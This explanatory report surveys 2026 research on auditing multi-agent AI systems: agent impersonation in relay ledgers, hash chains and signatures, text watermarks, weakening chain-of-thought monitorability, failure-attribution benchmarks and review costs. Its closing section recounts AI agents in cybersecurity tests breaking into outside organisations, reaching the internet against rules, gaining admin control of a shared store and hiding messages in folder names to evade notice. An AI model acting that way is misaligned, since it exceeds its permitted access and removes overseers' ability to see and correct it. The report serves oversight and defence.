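In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research. In such research, one agent might define a group of patients, another check the doses, and a third review the result against a guideline. If the result is wrong, the research group needs to know which agent produced which part.

The test system had two agents, a worker and a reviewer, each running in its own container (a sealed-off software environment) on its own network. All their messages went through a relay, which checked whether the sender's role allowed the message, passed it on and recorded it in a ledger. The researchers assumed that an outsider had taken control of the worker. They then made 100 attempts at each of twelve kinds of violation to test whether the system still met four requirements derived from rules on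 accountability and record-keeping.

| Requirement | Meaning | Violations the standard relay blocked | Violations the strengthened relay blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Each agent stays within its role and contacts others only through the relay | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Attribution | The record links every action to the agent that took it | 0 of 200 | 300 of 300 |
| Non-interference | No agent can read or alter another agent's work | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
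| Protected oversight | Agents cannot read the ledger, and data leaves only by approved routes | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The strengthened relay had 100 more attribution trials than the standard version because one test was to send a message without a credential, and the standard version did not use credentials.

In 100 trials the worker sent messages posing as the reviewer. The standard ledger recorded all of them but listed the reviewer as the sender. When the worker read messages meant for another component, the ledger recorded nothing. When the worker marked such messages as handled, the ledger showed an ordinary acknowledgement without identifying the agent that made it. An investigator relying on this ledger would have examined the reviewer's model, prompt and data, and left the worker running.

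Connexin had passed its own checks before the study, but these tested only whether it worked as designed. Alzahrani and Alaskar say that a trusted but wrong log is arguably worse than a missing one, because it makes reviewers confident in wrong conclusions. The wrong entries did at least show that a message had been sent and when.

The tests were scripted, and software that accepts a false name once will normally accept it again, so perfect scores from 100 trials are little more informative than perfect scores from a few. They show that this design had the flaw, but not how many companies use a similar design.

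### Identity from credentials

The standard relay took the sender's name from the message itself. A message that named the reviewer therefore went into the ledger under the reviewer's name, whoever had sent it. The strengthened relay gives each agent a credential, a random code that it must include with every request. The relay then handles a message as follows:

1. It looks up which agent holds the credential.
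2. It compares that agent with the sender named in the message.
3. If the two match, it applies the usual rules about who may send what to whom.
4. If they differ, it refuses the message and records both the real sender and the claimed one.

With this change, the ledger correctly identified the worker in all 100 impersonation trials and for every refused attempt to read or acknowledge another component's messages. The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of code and added about 0.23 milliseconds to each handoff. With 16 senders at once, the relay's throughput fell by 8%, from 706 to 651 messages a second. Neither slowdown would matter much in this system, where a message typically took 265 milliseconds to arrive because agents checked for new ones only every half second.

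An insurer could have the same problem without an attacker. Suppose a developer copies the assessment agent's settings to create a second agent and forgets to change the name. A relay that reads names from messages would log both agents as one. Credentials would separate them only if the developer had not copied the credential too, so each running copy of an agent needs its own credential.

A credential also does not show whether a message is true. If the triage agent misreads £1,200 as £12,000, the ledger will record the wrong figure and correctly show that it came from that agent. A credential does not show which model the agent is running either. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated agents from different organisations working together and found that identity checks missed every case in which someone had swapped an agent's model, because the agent's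 key and certificate stayed the same. Comparing the running model with the approved one caught every swap.

The clinical experiment used one relay, two agents and one machine, with no language model, so it shows what a compromised agent could do to the record but not what a real model would do. Alzahrani and Alaskar designed the strengthened relay after finding the weaknesses, so its perfect score shows only that the repairs worked against those twelve tests, and the relay may have other weaknesses. They note that someone able to read the relay's traffic could still steal a credential, and suggest signed messages as a stronger safeguard.

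### A chain of three entries

Credentials help the relay record the correct name, but someone could edit the entry afterwards. Evidence integrity is therefore one of the conditions for an audit, and hash chains and digital signatures are meant to reveal such edits.

The fingerprints in a hash chain come from a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Shaw gives the rule as hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ joins the previous fingerprint to the entry before hashing. SHA-256 is a standard hash function designed to make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

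A much weaker rule makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each new fingerprint is the remainder when 7 times the previous fingerprint, plus the amount in pounds, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 0, so the first entry, £1,200, gives 203. The second, £12,000, gives 7 × 203 + 12,000 = 13,421, which leaves a remainder of 460.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 1 says £12,000 |
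|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage agent passes on the claim | £1,200 | 203 | 36 |
| 2. Assessment agent approves it | £12,000 | 460 | 288 |
| 3. Payment agent pays it | £12,000 | 265 | 58 |

These entries show that the extra nought appeared after the triage agent had passed on the right figure. Suppose someone responsible for the assessment agent changes entry 1 to £12,000 to make it look as if the triage agent made the mistake. An auditor who recalculates the first fingerprint will get 36, but the fingerprint in the log is 203, so the edit is obvious.

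A more careful forger would replace all three fingerprints with 36, 288 and 58, and the altered chain would pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, notes that if someone with privileged access rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere. If the insurer had sent the original final fingerprint, 265, to an outside service that evening, the auditor would see that 58 did not match it.

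A digital signature makes such a rewrite harder. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A forger can calculate the fingerprint 58 but needs the private key to sign it, so the insurer should keep that key away from people who can edit the log. If each agent signs its entries with its own key, the signature also links each entry to the agent that wrote it, provided nobody has stolen or shared the key.

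In the $450 refund example, the chain would still verify if entry 3 disappeared, and so would the signatures on the other two entries. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashing it in five runs. The database lost seven confirmed decisions, at least one in each run, yet all five shortened chains passed verification. An outside copy of the latest fingerprint would reveal the loss only if someone had made the copy after the missing entries went in.

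Neither method can detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If Connexin's standard relay had chained and signed its ledger, it would have preserved all 100 wrong names with valid signatures. Counting correct entries can also give a misleading total. In another of Shaw's tests, 65 calls appeared both as recorded decisions and as calls that ran without a decision, because the agent's software had stopped waiting for slow answers.

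The system in *aiAuthZ* lets an organisation respect a customer's right to have personal data erased while keeping the log's tamper protection. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log would break the chain, so the system calculates the chain from a fingerprint of the sensitive content, which allows the content itself to be deleted. An insurer could erase a customer's invoice and still prove that the payment agent made a decision at 14:02, but an auditor could no longer check the decision against the invoice.

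### The time a signed log takes

Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text of the call, scans it for signs of risk, applies the organisation's policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, these steps added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to answer, so the median delay is less than 1% of even the shortest typical response time.

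The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole check, and the cryptography probably accounts for very little of it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that signing took about 0.10 milliseconds and updating the hash chain took less than 0.015. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into the operating system, reports an even lower figure for a hash-chained audit record.

Saving the record in a database takes longer. In Shaw's system, a single writer needed a median of 15.6 milliseconds per entry.

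| Operation | Time in milliseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained audit record | 0.0007 | *Governed MCP* |
| Signature | 0.10 | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| All security checks on a request | 0.17 | Nguyen and Husain |
| Extra time for a strengthened handoff | 0.23 | Alzahrani and Alaskar |
| Whole check before a tool call, with a signed record | 8.3 | Nian and colleagues |
| Chained entry saved in a database | 15.6 | Shaw |

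These times come from different machines and designs, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. They also don't cover storing or reading the logs.

Each entry in a chain has to wait for the one before it, which limits how many decisions a single chain can record per second. Shaw found that one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. Each entry held up the next for about 13 milliseconds. Writing to disk took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest was spent exchanging messages with the database and running the program itself. At that rate, an insurer that makes 10,000 payments a month, with 50 recorded decisions behind each, could record the whole month's decisions in less than two and a half hours. A very large company might need several chains.

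A slow database is a more serious problem for a system that cannot act without a record. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip to the database, only about 12% of the requests sent during the slowdown received a decision. An insurer using this design would have a trustworthy log of its payments, but would be unable to make most of them during such a slowdown.

Checks can also stop legitimate work. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 legitimate payments would hold up about 120 of them, which would probably bother customers more than an 8-millisecond delay.

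Shaw's measurements come from a single laptop. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence, including the Aegis tests, comes from tools they developed, and that they have not fully audited any one system. The finding that signing adds little overhead is still believable, because separate groups reached it using different software. The other figures need testing in a working company, where many agents would share a busy network.

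### Who wrote this, if the log is gone?

People often have an agent's text but not its log. Someone may have pasted the agent's answer into an email, or another company may hold the records and refuse to share them. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify which agent wrote each passage. *Auditable Agents* cites their results as evidence that some accountability remains possible without logs.

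The method puts a hidden statistical mark in each agent's writing. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that makes some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text and scores how well each agent's pattern fits. A lasting change in which agent's pattern fits best suggests that another agent took over.

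A simplified calculation shows why this needs a fair amount of text. Suppose a key favours half the possible words at each point, and the marked agent picks a favoured word 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a 25-word message, the auditor would expect about 15 favoured words instead of 12 or 13, a difference that often arises by chance. In 400 words, the auditor would expect about 240 instead of 200, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. A bare figure such as "£12,000" is far too short to identify the agent that wrote it.

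With four to six agents, the hidden-mark method attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models, given only the text, attributed at most about 32% correctly. A statistical method that compared passages with a prototype of each agent reached 73–77% without hidden marks, so the marks improved accuracy but did not account for most of it.

Finding the agent that caused a failure was much harder. The researchers used transcripts of failed runs, labelled with the agent at fault and the step where things went wrong. With the agents' names intact, three diagnostic procedures identified the agent at fault in 33–54% of the marked transcripts. After the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to 21.5–24.5%. Without the hidden marks, it fell further, to 0–4.2%.

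Removing names from the transcripts lowered accuracy in identifying the agent that caused a failure from 33–54% to 21.5–24.5%. *Auditable Agents* reports the lower range close to a figure of 82–87%, but the 82–87% is for identifying who wrote the words, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the effect of removing names. Even with names, the best procedure picked the wrong agent almost half the time, so organisations with good logs can still misidentify the agent at fault. On the original transcripts, no procedure found the exact step at fault in more than about 26% of cases.

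The method can identify which agent wrote a text only if the organisation marked the text as it was written and kept the keys. It therefore doesn't work on emails sent before marking began. The organisation also needs enough control over how its models choose words, which it may not have with a rented model. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks. The researchers assumed honest agents and did not test whether someone could remove or forge the marks.

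The method could show an insurer which agent drafted a disputed letter, but it could not recover a deleted approval or a message between agents that never appeared in the final text. Payment instructions also leave little room for a hidden mark because they consist mostly of fixed fields and numbers.

### Can an auditor rely on recorded reasoning?

A signed copy of a model's reasoning text proves that the model wrote the text, but not that the text describes what led the assessment agent to approve £12,000.

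Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising way to notice an intention to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the method might stop working as developers changed their models.

Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of new models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to.

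A model that needs to write less can leave fewer clues to its reasons, even without deliberately hiding anything. The tests of omission used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave out important information in ordinary work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

Reasoning text is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide what to check. If the assessment agent wrote "the invoice total is £12,000", the investigator can check the invoice and the message from the triage agent. If the agent wrote that it had checked the policy limit but a complete trace contains no policy lookup, the trace is better evidence. The blurred figure on the invoice may have affected the decision even if the reasoning text does not mention it.

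## How many people it takes to read agent logs, and what they cost to keep

Even a complete and accurate log is useful to an organisation only if someone reads it. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well models find faults in agents' logs, how long people take to do the same, and how often two readers agree. Their results allow a rough estimate of how many staff an organisation would need and how much of the reading AI could do.

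### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the task that many later studies have adopted, which is to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent at fault in each log and the step of its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a log has several such errors, the right answer is the earliest.

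Choosing the smallest t settles some disputes by convention. In the earlier example of the blurred invoice, the triage agent is at fault under this rule because it acted first, but the insurer might do better to fix the assessment agent, which ignored the warning.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, step by step until it reported a mistake, and by having it repeatedly choose which half of the log held the error. Reading everything at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible for the error, and was right in 53.5% of logs. Reading step by step usually worked best for finding the step where the decisive error occurred, but even the best method found it in only 14.2% of logs. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

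In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues asked models to find every error in a trace. Annotators had marked 841 errors in the 148 traces, which were in OpenTelemetry's format. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the location and the type of an error. On traces of web research, it scored 55% for location alone. Three of the eight models could not process the coding traces because these averaged over 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

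Many newer methods narrow the search before they name the step at fault. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tests a list of possible errors against the whole trace and then looks for the agent responsible. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between decisions, messages and tool results back towards the source of the error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run itself. For the insurance claim, one rule might be that the approved amount must match the invoice. Software checks each step against the rules, and a model uses the list of violations to choose the step at fault.

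Other methods collect new evidence. Wang and colleagues describe one that compares repeated runs of the same task to find the actions most associated with failure, and another that changes a suspect message and reruns the rest of the task. An insurer could safely use the second only on a copy of its system that cannot pay real money.

The 2026 results are better, but they vary widely with the length and type of run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on 1,140 failed runs, most far longer than those in Who&When. The table gives the best result for each group of runs in that study and in AgentRx.

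| Study and task | Median length in steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues, cloud incidents | 3 | 82.5% |
| Barke and colleagues, mixed tasks | 10 | 61.5% |
| Barke and colleagues, web and file tasks | 33 | 36.4% |
| Barke and colleagues, retail customer service | 36 | 42.7% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, five kinds of task | 145 | 24.1% |

Short runs are easier partly because they have fewer steps to choose from. In a three-step run, a random guess would be right a third of the time. The tasks and definitions also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

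Better models help somewhat. The best method found the exact step in 30.0% of a subset of 200 long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 31.5% with Kimi K3. FALAT found it in 2.8% of the full set with a cheaper model, and in 11% to 18% of the subset with four other models. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher scores, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, from a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the log.

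Some of these scores reflect how people wrote the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the log. In three groups of customer-service runs, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labels put the fault at that point. When the researchers replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them.

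The same objection is weaker against the newer results on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published step accuracy is 28% on logs from the dataset's one hand-built system and 52% on logs from the automatically generated systems, while the best simple rules score 12% and 16% respectively. Guessing works better for identifying the agent at fault than the step. In the long runs, always naming the role most often at fault in that kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the best method.

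### How long people take, and how often they agree

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes each. Barke and colleagues report an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run across 170 runs, depending on the task. In TRAIL, one reading took 30 minutes for a web research trace and 40 for a coding trace. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes respectively.

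Shorter runs did not take much less time to read. The cloud incidents had a median of three steps, each containing about eight smaller steps, and took 22 minutes, while customer-service runs of 36 steps took 20 minutes. A reader has to understand the task, the tools and the rules before judging any step. A claims specialist who reads the same kind of trace every day would presumably get faster, but none of these studies measured that.

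Most of these readers also knew that the run had failed. Someone checking ordinary claims would not know whether a run had failed, and might spend as long on a sound run as on a faulty one.

Two readers of the same run often disagree about where it went wrong. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It is (p − q) / (1 − q), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and q is the share expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when faults are rare. If two reviewers each approve 95% of claims, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only about 0.47.

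Readers agree well on whether a run succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 when pairs of graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. Readers agree less on where the fault lies. In the study by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, pairs of annotators named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used three annotators for each of 110 coding runs, and in 24 runs no two annotators picked the same step.

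Other studies found more agreement. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step in coding runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94 across several kinds of label, but both annotators worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

These disagreements make the models' scores look better. A model that finds the labelled step in 30% of long runs is doing poorly, but two trained people working separately choose the same step in only 40%. The comparison is rough because experts reviewed disagreements before fixing the final labels. The insurer should therefore not rely on one reviewer's opinion to decide which team pays for a mistake, although getting a second opinion doubles the reading time.

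### Better summaries for human readers

Agent logs are hard to read partly because of how tools display them. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and all eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the logs what a system had done. Some took notes and rebuilt the agents' plans by hand.

DiLLS uses a language model to summarise a run in three layers. The top layer shows the overall plans and how they changed, the middle layer shows the actions taken under each plan, and the bottom layer shows the original log entries. A reader can start from a failed plan and open only the entries beneath it.

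Twelve developers then spent up to 20 minutes on each of two failed runs, one with DiLLS summaries and one with the plain log in time order. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the plain log. Three people examined each run under each condition. With DiLLS, all three identified 58% of the failures that any of them reported, compared with 20% for the plain log. The developers also rated their confidence higher with DiLLS, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42.

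The gain is large, but the study was small, and most participants worked only in research. Sheng and colleagues do not report how many of the reported failures were real. The closer agreement suggests that the extra failures reported were more than random guesses, but participants could also have agreed more because they all read the same summary and accepted its mistakes. In an audit, a reviewer would therefore still have to check the original entries.

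### An illustrative storage bill

Suppose a run has n = 100 steps, each step adds k = 1,000 tokens of new text, and a token takes up b = 4 bytes. This value of k is realistic for long runs, since *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that failed search runs averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, or about 890 tokens per message.

The size of the log depends mainly on whether the software saves repeated text. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole history so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the software saves the entire prompt every time, it stores 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2 and 100,000 at step 100. For n steps that each add k tokens of b bytes, the log takes up k × b × n(n + 1)/2 bytes if the software saves every full prompt, and k × b × n bytes if it saves only the new text.

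Both totals grow by a factor of R × D if an organisation does R runs a day and keeps the logs for D days. The table uses 1,000 runs a day, with logs kept for six months (182.5 days). Its assumed prices are 2 cents per gigabyte per month for plain cloud storage and 50 cents per gigabyte to load logs into a searchable service.

| | Whole prompt at every step | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20.2 MB | 0.4 MB |
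| Six months of runs | 3.7 TB | 73 GB |
| Storing six months of runs, per month | $74 | $1.50 |
| Loading new logs, per month | $307 | $6 |

Saving whole prompts takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space as saving only the new text, or about 50 times as much in this example. Doubling the length of a run doubles the new text but roughly quadruples the total for whole prompts. Real traces vary widely in size. Those in TRAIL's web research set averaged about 287,000 tokens, or 1.1 MB at 4 bytes per token, and the largest had 7.5 million tokens, or 30 MB.

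Saving only new text can mislead investigators, because many agents shorten or summarise their history when it grows too long. If the assessment agent's software had dropped the message containing £1,200 before the approval, the log would still contain it, and an investigator might wrongly assume that it was still in the model's prompt. The insurer can avoid this by also recording every deletion and summary, along with a fingerprint of each complete prompt to confirm that investigators have reconstructed it correctly.

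Even the larger storage bill is small. The federal agency that collected 7 terabytes of ordinary logs a day would collect 3.7 terabytes in about 13 hours. If searching, indexing and backups made the insurer's costs ten times higher, it would pay about $3,800 a month. A company with a million runs a day would have a serious storage bill, but at 1,000 runs a day, reading the logs costs more than storing them.

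### An illustrative staffing bill

If each review takes 30 minutes, reading 1,000 runs a day takes 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 63 reviewers at eight hours each. In general, the number of reviewers needed is R × m / h, where R is the number of runs a day, m is the hours it takes to review one run, and h is the hours each reviewer works in a day. If the agents run all week and reviewers work five days, the insurer needs about 88 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

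| Time per run | Reviewers to read every run | Reading time for a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 42 | 3.3 hours a day |
| 30 minutes | 62 | 5 hours a day |
| 120 minutes, with repeated checks | 250 | 20 hours a day |

Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per trace. At that rate, reading all of a day's 1,000 runs once would cost $12,660, far more than storing and loading the logs for a month.

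Hiring 62 people to reread the work of three agents would probably wipe out the savings from automation, so no insurer would do it. Reading a random 1% of claims takes only five hours a day, but it finds rare faults slowly. Suppose one claim a day goes wrong in the same way. Each day the sample has a 1% chance of including it, so on average 100 days pass before anyone reads a faulty claim, and by then about 100 customers have received the wrong amount. After a month, there is still a 74% chance that nobody has found the fault.

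That assumes the reviewer recognises the fault. If f faults occur per day, reviewers read a share s of runs, and a reviewer notices a fault with probability d, the average wait until one is noticed is about 1 / (f × s × d) days when faults are rare in the sample. If the reviewer notices half of the faults, the average wait rises from 100 days to 200.

Choosing runs by risk finds some faults sooner. In the earlier example, the insurer made 60 payments above £5,000 in a month, so reading the logs for all of them would take 30 hours. This would catch the £12,000 payment, but reviewers would find a £1,200 claim paid as £4,800 only if it fell in the random sample.

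### Sampling what to keep

Many tracing systems also store only a sample of runs. They can select a run when it starts or when it ends, and the timing affects which faults are recorded.

With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. It might, for example, keep every trace whose ID falls in a chosen tenth of the possible values. Each component receives the decision with the trace ID and saves spans only for the chosen runs. This is cheap, but a run that goes wrong is no more likely to be kept than any other, because when the claim form arrives, nobody knows that the claim will end in a £12,000 payment.

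With tail sampling, the software holds all the spans until the run ends and then applies rules such as "keep every run with an error or a payment above £5,000". This preserves more of the interesting runs but needs more temporary storage. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and each waits ten days for a loss adjuster, the software must hold 10,000 unfinished runs, which take up about 200 gigabytes if the spans include whole prompts.

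Tail sampling also requires someone to know in advance what a bad run looks like. Naagarajan and Streif study "silent failures", in which the agent leaves the task undone but reports no error and answers fluently. A rule that keeps only runs that report errors would discard these. The £12,000 payment raised no error either, so only the rule about amounts would keep that run.

Broken traces make both head and tail sampling worse. When a claim's trace splits in two at a queue, each half gets its own sampling decision. With independent head sampling at 10%, the insurer would keep both halves of only 1% of claims. Tail sampling would keep the half with the large payment but might discard the half with the original invoice.

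A sample can support an estimate, but it cannot replace an audit record because it will probably not include the trace of any particular disputed payment. A sample with no violations also cannot prove that the insurer always followed a rule. After six months of reading ten runs a day, the insurer would have read 1,825 of 182,500 runs. If none of those broke the rule, it could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below about 3 in 1,825, which still allows for about 300 violations across all the runs.

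Since storage costs so little at this scale, the insurer would do better to keep every trace and have staff read only a sample. When a fault turns up on day 100, staff can search the earlier runs for the same pattern and find the other customers affected. If the insurer had discarded 99% of its traces, it could correct the fault but would struggle to trace the past payments.

### Can AI do the reading?

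Organisations could use a model to read the logs instead of staff. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model labels the steps of a run in three to five seconds, for a fraction of a cent per call. Barke and colleagues put the cost of diagnosing a failed run with GPT-5 at $0.05 for the model alone and $0.18 with their generated rules. At 1,000 runs a day, diagnosis would cost $50 to $180 a day, compared with $12,660 for human readers at TRAIL's rate.

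The runs in AgentRx averaged only about 8,500 tokens, though. If the cost rose in proportion to length, runs of 100,000 tokens would cost roughly $600 to $2,100 a day. That is still much cheaper than people, but enough to exhaust a small team's budget. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a separate copy of Claude to read each trace, and its budget covered only 96 of the records in the collection. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 of them.

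Accuracy is a greater obstacle than cost. A model that finds the exact step in 24% to 32% of long runs can suggest where to look, but it is not accurate enough to establish who was responsible. In the full test by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, the best method chose a step within five of the labelled one in 37.4% of runs. AI readers may also mistake a consequence for a cause. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the run much later.

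Models do better at finding patterns across many runs than at diagnosing individual ones. In the hand-built system in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite making many errors on individual logs. That result could help a claims manager decide which agent to repair first, but it would not tell a customer what happened to one claim.

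All these tests start with a run that has already failed. To replace the 62 reviewers, a model would first have to find the failures among many successful runs, which leads to false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares the model's internal activity during a run with its activity in known successful runs. When they allowed it to flag 10% of successful runs by mistake, a quarter of its alerts were correct if 5% of all runs had failed, and 6% were correct if only 1% had failed.

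These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. With 1,000 runs a day and 10 failures, it would correctly flag about six failures and wrongly flag 99 successful runs. Checking all 105 alerts at 30 minutes each would take nearly seven reviewers, compared with 62 to check every run, but the detector would still miss about four failures a day.

The table applies the same rates to the fault that occurs once a day. It assumes that there are no other faults, that reviewers always recognise this one, and that the detector has an independent 63% chance of catching it each time it occurs.

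| Method | Human reading per day | Average wait to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Read every run | 500 hours | 1 day |
| Read 10 random runs | 5 hours | 100 days |
| Read every alert | 50 hours | 1.6 days |
| Read 10 random alerts | 5 hours | 16 days |

For the same five hours of work, the detector would reduce the wait from 100 days to 16. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first could reduce it further, and Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. The estimate generously assumes that the detector has a fresh chance of catching a fault each day. If the detector cannot recognise a kind of fault, it may miss that fault every day, and only the random sample would reveal it.

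The insurer may not be able to use this detector, because it needs separate calibration for each kind of work and access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model usually do not have. Detectors that used only text did worse in the main test. Naagarajan and Streif also asked a small open model, Mistral-24B, to judge the transcripts, and it labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Stronger models may do better, but part of the problem was missing evidence. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a polite closing message could follow either a success or a failure.

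An ordinary program that checks the result is enough to catch some faults. If the claim form asks for the amount, software can compare it with the payment and flag a mismatch, such as £1,200 against £12,000, at almost no cost. Models are more useful when the rule requires judgement, such as whether the photographs match the damage described.

Researchers who need reliable labels divide the work between models and people. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 marked suspicious parts of each trace, and annotators then checked, moved or rejected its suggestions. This saves reading time, but annotators may overlook anything the model did not mark. Huang and colleagues found that two models agreed on 91% of labels, but the comparison covered only 22 labels, and two models can miss the same problems.

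An insurer that relies on AI models to read its logs also needs people to read some of the runs the models passed as sound, because people have no other way to find out what the models miss. In the example with 10 failures a day, the model would miss about four, which would be among the 895 unflagged runs. A reviewer who spent five hours a day reading ten of those runs would find a missed failure about once every 24 days, and could need most of a year to find a dozen.

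## What incident reports show about missing or unread logs

An organisation that learns late of an agent's mistake may have kept no record of it, or nobody may have read the record. Surveys rarely separate these two cases, but incident reports sometimes can. Finding the event in an old log shows that the record went unread. If there is no entry, investigators have to work from other evidence.

The best-documented cases of 2026 come from AI developers and testers. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations outside those tests.

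| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Security alerts and logs at both companies |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic on 24 July | Transcripts of test runs |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic in August | Transcripts of test runs |
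| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security staff on 28 July | Network monitoring, then transcripts |

### OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May

OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test. Many agents took part, cooperating through a channel nobody had designed.

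OpenAI's technical report traces the channel to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed. The agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so the credentials alone could not show which agent had left a note.

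People at OpenAI came across the agents' activity several times before they connected it to Hugging Face:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
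- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had made the store unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems, and the next day it linked this to Hugging Face.

Staff had read some of the records more than seven weeks before the company understood what was happening, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI states that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although responders had identified the board about a week earlier. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

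More logging would not have fixed that, and the agents' next step would have been hard to detect even with a good log. On 8 July they rebuilt the message board by writing messages into the names of folders. Programmers log the handoffs they expect, and few would expect one in a folder name. The store's ordinary log could have shown the new folders, but someone would have had to think of reading their names as messages. An insurer might face a milder version of this problem if two agents began leaving each other instructions in the notes field of a claim file.

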